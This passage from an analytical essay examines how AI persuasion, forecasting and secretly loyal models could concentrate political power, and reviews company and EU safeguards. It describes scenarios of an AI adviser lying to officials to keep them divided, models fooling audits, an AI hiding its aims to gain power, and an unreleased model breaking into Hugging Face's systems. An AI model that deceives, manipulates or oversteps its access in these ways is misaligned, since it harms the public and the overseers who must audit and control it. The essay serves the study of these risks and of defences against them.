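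Lasting control would require winning many votes. If the opponents decided afresh each time, the company would win ten votes in a row only 0.4% of the time. But if members who switched kept trusting the adviser, the first vote could determine the rest, and the chance of winning all ten would stay at 58%. A court could still order the company to hand over its records of the conversations, or the legislature could cancel the contract.

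### Keeping opponents apart

Someone who already has influence can protect it by convincing each opponent that resistance is hopeless. Forethought points out that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. In one of its scenarios, most of a country's military uses the same AI adviser. A few senior officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers who might have resisted if the outcome had seemed uncertain don't, so the coup succeeds.

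Linch counts changing what people expect others to do as a form of persuasion. This could work without soldiers too, much as an AI might reassure suspicious engineers one by one. For example, if 20 ministers wanted to replace a prime minister who favours an AI company, the company's assistant could discourage them by telling each one that the others are loyal.

If each of the 20 had an independent 10% chance of phoning a colleague to check, there would be an 88% chance that at least one called. Lying about other people's intentions therefore suits a coup that ends within hours better than decades of rule. To keep ministers divided for longer, the assistant would need a less obvious method, such as reminding each of them what happened to the last rebels.

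Opponents who do find each other still have to convince people with power. In the OpenBrain scenario, the heads of rival companies suspect the CEO and insist on having their own AI systems audit his. His AI is advanced enough to fool the tests, and officials attribute the complaints to envy. An auditor with equally good AI might have stopped him here.

### What a government can seize

The main objection is that states still have armies, police and the power to confiscate. An AI may persuade millions of people, but it runs on computers in buildings that police can enter. In a comment on an article about AI companies overpowering nations, Linch called partial or full nationalisation much more likely.

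In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the blogger nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve just the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The estimates combine gut judgements with a simple model, so the ranking of routes is more useful than the percentages.

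Hadshar, who is known for describing how power could become concentrated without a coup, makes a related concession. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, she gives one argument that power grabs are the most important route to extreme concentration, because it is hard to end up with one person in charge without them. She adds that it may still be best to intervene early, when a power grab looks more like a slow erosion of checks and balances.

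If this is right, AI persuasion is most dangerous when it helps someone who already commands force. A president with a loyal AI doesn't have to worry about the police confiscating it, and can use it to win over a legislature or choose which laws to enforce against opponents. A company would have to make an agreement with such a president or keep the government from seeing the company as a threat.

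### Hume's reply

David Hume's 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* gives a reason to doubt that force is more basic than belief. Hume argued that subjects always outnumber their rulers, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. A sultan might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinions. A tyrant has little strength of his own, and people fear him largely because they expect others to obey him.

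In August 1991, for example, the Soviet defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB joined a coup, which gave the plotters formal command of nearly all the force in the country. But key units would not storm the Russian parliament, where crowds had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Confiscating an AI company's computers also depends on what people believe. Suppose five people must agree to it in turn: a minister, a government lawyer, a judge, a police commander and the engineer who cuts the power. If an AI adviser has a 30% chance of talking each of them out of it, the chance that all five agree is only 17%.

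However, governments can replace people who refuse. If each role has three candidates and only one needs to be willing, the seizure goes ahead 87% of the time. To stop it, the AI would have to win over all three candidates for at least one role before anyone outside its influence became alarmed.

Hume also noticed that people feel a long-established government has a right to rule, which favours the state over any new challenger. Soldiers who have always taken orders from a president won't start taking them from a software company just because it makes better arguments. His reply is therefore strongest when someone influences the existing chain of command and leaves it in place, as the CEO in the OpenBrain scenario does. It doesn't show that such influence would last, because opinion can also turn against the person exerting it.

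### Machines that don't need convincing

Hume's argument assumes that rulers need people. Forethought notes that today's dictators still rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and warns that AI could end this dependence. Robots and software could be made to obey one leader, who could then replace even his closest supporters. Strikes would no longer put pressure on him if machines did the work.

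While robots are replacing soldiers, persuasion might briefly become more powerful. Many soldiers can refuse an order that 100,000 of them must obey, but if a hundred officers command an army of robots, someone needs to influence only those hundred. Once the robots obey a single person, that person no longer needs to persuade anyone, and their rule rests on force.

AI systems with a secret loyalty could influence institutions without persuading the people in charge of them. Forethought thinks the most likely source of such a loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company, who could instruct one generation of AI systems to pass it on to the next. Governments and armies might then adopt these systems without knowing about the loyalty. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it was still very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. It expects this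 to become easier as AI takes over AI development, because fewer people would see what was happening.

Better AI would also help auditors look for hidden loyalties, but the auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, or too little access to its training data. Like Crypto AG's machines, a secretly loyal AI would let its owner exploit customers who thought they had bought protection. It could also do its best work for its owner and slightly worse work for everyone else, which would give the owner an advantage even if every government had the same product.

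Most of Forethought's scenarios end in a coup, which involves force. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though they rarely occur in mature democracies. Forethought expects persuasion and political strategy to help a leader win large majorities, find legal loopholes and remove checks one at a time, until few people could stop the final step. It doesn't claim that better persuasion alone could replace an army.

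### How long a lead lasts

*Exclusive access* is the use of an AI capability while rivals lack it. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could matter far more. She thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead at that point would soon have vastly more powerful AI than its competitors.

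The table shows what happens to a four-month lead. In the first three rows, the rival stays four months behind.

| Speed of progress | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at the old rate | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the old rate | 4 | 4 months |
| Both twice as fast | 8 | 4 months |
| Both ten times as fast | 40 | 4 months |
| Leader twice as fast for a year, rival at the old rate | 16 | 16 months |

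If progress speeds up for everyone, the leader gets a bigger advantage but no more time to use it. That helps someone planning a cyberattack, which might take only days. It helps much less with winning an election and replacing officials, because voters and institutions work to their own timetables. One developer pulling away from the rest therefore matters more for gaining power without force than for a coup.

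METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives some evidence on whether this is happening in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

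These figures don't show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals. On one benchmark, its models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

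The lead could grow, though. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors by themselves, less than a year away. Rivals can use a leader's public models to speed up their own research, but not the models it keeps private.

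Companies already use models internally for months before they release them. If a rival is four months behind and waits three months to release its own model, the public could wait seven months for a model as good as the leader's unreleased one. Forethought expects even a company's own employees to lose access to the most dangerous capabilities, while executives might demand unrestricted use for themselves. If AI also replaced most of the researchers, a few people could hide how good their best model was.

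Open models limit how long an ability stays exclusive, because they are only months behind the leading models and nobody can easily withdraw them. But a good model is of limited use without enough computers to run it. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A small group with an open model could handle one conversation with an official as well as a large company could, but it could not analyse millions of conversations every day to find possible deals.

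The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Linch still considers persuasion one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about because of its role in early routes to AI takeover. He defines superhuman persuasion as being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, which does not require anything like hypnosis. But after METR's report, he now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhumanly persuasive AI will arrive before AI research is fully automated.

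Evolution also gives a reason to expect this order. People have competed to persuade each other throughout human history, and good persuaders probably had more children, whereas skill at proving theorems gave our ancestors no such advantage. Humans may therefore be closer to the limit of what is possible in persuasion than in mathematics or programming. AI also gets quick feedback on whether a program works, but may wait months to learn whether a political alliance held. If automated research comes first, whoever controls it might soon have weapons and hacking tools that make persuasion less necessary.

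### What could make control permanent

A ruler who gained power through information would still have to keep it. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar said that regimes such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because they had rivals. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outperformed the Soviet Union. A single power that controlled the whole world would face neither threat.

Hadshar also suggested that AI might enforce agreements permanently. Several governments could then divide up the world's resources and have AI systems punish anyone who broke the deal. She stressed that this might not be technically possible. The governments would also have to trust systems that none of them could later switch off, and each would have reason to look for a way out of the deal.

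In both possibilities, power is already extremely concentrated. They might explain how control could last, but not how better forecasts and arguments would produce it. Until power is that concentrated, an outvoted party can win the next election and a foreign government can refuse a product it distrusts.

### An AI acting for itself

People who use a loyal AI can hold office, own companies and give lawful orders. An AI acting for itself would need humans to do these things for it, and any of them might betray it or change their mind. It could hide its aims by letting them believe it served theirs. The AI Futures Project points out that, from the outside, a CEO seizing power with a loyal AI looks basically identical to an AI exploiting a CEO before turning on him. The CEO can't inspect the AI's goals either, which could deter some plotters.

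Such an AI also faces a problem that human rulers don't. If it could persuade people but couldn't yet run power stations, mines and chip factories, it would still need humans to keep it running. One solution would be to convince governments that AI was safe and that they should build robots faster. It would then need to keep its influence only until the robots could replace the people it depended on.

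If an AI sought power for itself, its makers could stop it more easily than anyone could stop a president, because they could retrain it or turn it off. But its makers are few, so it would have fewer people to mislead. If it succeeded, it would not grow old or need an heir. A human dictator's AI could also outlast him, and Forethought warns that it might keep pursuing his goals far into the future.

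## Safeguards that companies and governments have adopted or proposed

AI companies and the EU have rules against using AI to manipulate people, but few of these rules restrict what a company does with its own best model. The rules mostly target premise 2, that AI can shift beliefs and choices enough to matter politically. None limits forecasting (premise 1), and a limit would be hard to justify because most uses of a good forecast are harmless or helpful. Researchers have also proposed ways to weaken the other three premises, such as giving rivals equally good AI and inspecting models for secret loyalties, but there is little direct evidence on how well these would work.

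### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In its 2023 safety rules, OpenAI rated the persuasiveness of its leading models and promised not to release one that it rated above "medium". It dropped persuasion from these rules in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a capability most closely only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
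- Tests can measure how close a model is to causing the harm.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could undo it.

OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. The definition of severe harm alone excludes the threat described here, because someone who gained permanent power without violence might kill nobody and damage no property. OpenAI therefore wouldn't have to track the risk even if all five premises were true.

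OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now deals with persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company also argues that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole.

Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI didn't even make persuasion a "research category", its label for risks that it can't yet measure well but promises to study. This objection seems right. OpenAI gave nuclear weapons that label partly because it can't fully study them without classified information, and it could have given persuasion the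 same label.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a different change. He wrote on X that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. *Levers* found that further training could raise a model's persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power did, so the change could matter for persuasion too.

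OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers around models in training and automatic monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The announcement doesn't mention persuasion. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

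These measures mainly help against an AI acting for itself. The monitors are meant to detect unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An executive can ask an obedient model to plan a lobbying campaign without doing any of these things.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the threshold, though the company still calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Before releasing such a model, Google DeepMind would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining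 risk is acceptable, and get internal approval.

The company may take into account that a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single release because it adds little danger. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft of a manipulative model, partly because it thinks manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself. The company is therefore assuming that premise 3 is at least partly false. The threshold also concerns people's interactions with the model, so it may not cover a model that ranks social media posts or selects the documents a minister reads. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the latest version an improvement but says the company still relies on its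 own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive AI in its 2024 scaling policy, but said it didn't yet understand them well enough to make commitments. It relies more on training. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to manipulate people and not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic's leaders control the training, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

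The evidence on whether training works is mixed. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote. However, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon after the constitution, promoted them more effectively than any other model tested.

### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ban applies only when the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

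The requirement of significant harm makes the ban hard to apply to elections. If an assistant covertly moved a million voters by one percentage point each, it might change the result, but a prosecutor would struggle to show significant harm to any one voter. The ban also does not cover honest persuasion, however one-sided or effective.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with power. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess and reduce four large-scale risks from their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation. The code's definition of manipulation covers attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would cover an AI that manipulated a nine-member committee making such decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed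 the code, but Meta refused.

The code leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they assess the risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU code and a Californian safety law. The framework sets three risk levels each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and that monitoring released models may work better than testing them beforehand. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate the public or undermine democracy, and none involves an adviser who misleads a few officials.

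Other laws require disclosure. Since 2019, California has banned using bots to influence people's votes while misleading them about the bots being artificial. The EU's AI Act has required chatbots since August 2026 to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither rule requires a company to tell users if it has instructed its assistant to favour a candidate.

Disclosure probably does little to weaken persuasion directly, since neither AI labels nor warnings of bias weakened it in the experiments described earlier. Telling the public which side an assistant favours could still help rivals and journalists respond.

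### When the developer is the user

Much of this threat comes from people who run AI companies, so it matters whether a rule applies to them.

| Rule | Whom it restricts | Developer's own use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on political campaigning | People who use its products | Not clearly covered |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Google DeepMind, before a public release | Extra safeguards not required |
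| Anthropic's constitution | Claude models for general use | Covered, but Anthropic can train other models |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Anyone who sells or uses such AI in the EU | Covered if significant harm is likely |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Partly covered, mainly for models on the market |

Google DeepMind thinks background checks and limits on access are enough to prevent insiders from misusing a manipulative model. These measures might stop a junior employee, but a chief executive can change who has access. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only when a model might get around human oversight.

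Under the AI Act, a model also need not count as being on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exempts a private model that predicts how regulators will vote. If the company then used the model to manipulate those regulators, the ban on manipulation might apply, but someone outside the company would first have to discover the manipulation.

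### How to test for manipulation

A rule about manipulative AI needs a way to tell which models are manipulative. Gausen compares five methods.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal tests | Whether a model refuses requests to manipulate people | Whether its attempts would succeed |
| Simulated users | Whether manipulation emerges during a long conversation | How real people would react |
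| Attacks by expert testers | Whether someone determined can make the model manipulate | How it affects ordinary users |
| Usage monitoring | What happens in real conversations | What users would have believed otherwise |
| Randomised human trials | Whether the AI changes what people think and do | Effects that take years, and harms too serious to risk |

Companies mostly use refusal tests and simulated users because they are cheap enough to repeat often. Gausen considers randomised trials the best way to measure effects on people.

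Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine such trials with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their views on a question about public policy, finance or health, then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in one version, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards slanted towards one side, so the trials measured the effect of a conversation beyond that of slanted reading. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action and put money towards it.

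The model changed both beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how often it succeeded, so a company can't show that a model is safe just by counting those tactics in its answers. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that the model was least effective on health, and that success on one subject didn't predict success on another. Results also differed between countries.

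These differences make thorough testing expensive. The nine trials had about 1,120 participants each. Trials of the same size on three subjects in each of the 27 EU countries would need about 91,000 people, and developers release new models every few months. A regulator could require human trials only for major releases and use cheaper tests in between. But a small update might then make a model much more persuasive without anyone noticing.

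OpenAI's preferred method is monitoring, which can detect a hundred accounts spreading the same story but not campaigns that run open models on computers OpenAI doesn't control. Monitoring also relies on the company to look for its own misconduct.

### Looking for a hidden bias

Publishing a chatbot's instructions, as xAI does for Grok, takes little effort and makes some bias easier to trace, but it can't reveal bias from training.

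Forethought proposes that independent evaluators also test what popular assistants say. They could check whether an assistant tells different audiences contradictory things, or becomes evasive when a question involves its maker's interests. They could also test whether people get worse at answering questions about a subject after discussing it with the assistant. This test could detect misleading omissions that a fact-checker would miss.

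Evaluators need standards for what is true, and a government could abuse those standards. Forethought warns that a law against blatant falsehoods by AI could be used to push a political agenda. It is more favourable to a ban on paying developers to make their AI favour whoever pays, which wouldn't require anyone to rule on what is true.

A secret loyalty is harder to find because the model may show it only rarely. If a model slants one answer in 100, an auditor who asks 300 random questions has a 95% chance of getting at least one slanted answer. If it slants one in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 questions for the same chance. In both cases, the auditor still has to recognise the slant.

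Forethought wants auditors to inspect the model itself, its training data and the code used to train it. An exercise at Anthropic in 2025 supports this. Researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. But these teams knew that something was wrong, and the model was no more advanced than the tools they could use, so an audit of a much stronger model could fail.

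Companies also have reasons to resist such audits. Training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report illustrate. Forethought adds that security measures should work against senior executives, so the people who run a company would have to give up some control over it. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks this would be harder if others had to agree to the change, for example because a government had written audits into its contracts.

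### Giving rivals the same AI

Wide access to the capability would weaken premise 4, that few actors hold it, and may also help defenders under premise 3. Forethought proposed in 2024 that AI companies, governments and opposition parties get strong forecasting and advisory AI at about the same time, so that they can check one another. Rivals with similar AI could also compete away most of a forecaster's trading profits and match a persuader's volume of claims.

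Wide access also helps attackers. If a company shares a model with 20 organisations and each independently has a 2% chance of misusing or leaking it within a year, there is about a 33% chance that at least one will. This risk may be acceptable for persuasion alone, because attackers already have good open models, but the same model might also help with cyberattacks or weapons.

The company could reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own computers and refusing dangerous requests. But the company could then see what the opposition was asking, so an opposition party that planned its campaign with the AI could reveal its strategy to the people it was supposed to check. Outside inspectors could verify that the company keeps these conversations private, though everyone would then have to trust the inspectors too.

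### Advisers who disagree

In its report on coups, Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would also weaken premise 5, since an official who trusts one company's AI adviser could hear objections from another's. Suppose each of three providers independently has a 5% chance of secret loyalty. The chance that at least two are secretly loyal is only 0.7%, so a majority vote among the three would be fairly safe. But the chance that at least one is secretly loyal is 14%, compared with 5% for a single provider, and all three would see the government's secrets.

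A government would also have to pay for three systems and decide what to do when they disagree. Forethought suggests a non-partisan agency that would use AI to inform decisions, or check whether other government AI is truth-seeking. If it worked well, officials could bring such disagreements to it. It would also be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to control what the government believed, including the president who appoints its head.

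Developers could instead change how each adviser behaves. Unlike the agent in Anthropic's trial with analysts, an adviser could present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Presenting both sides has a drawback when one side is plainly wrong, as with most conspiracy theories. A disloyal agent could also write a weak case for an option it opposes.

Having officials write down their views before consulting an AI might help less than it seems, because the analysts often changed their minds even after taking a position. But the written record would let an auditor check later whether the AI's advice kept moving officials in the same direction. A minister who gets 50 recommendations a day won't do this for all of them, but she could do it for appointments, budgets and changes to election law.
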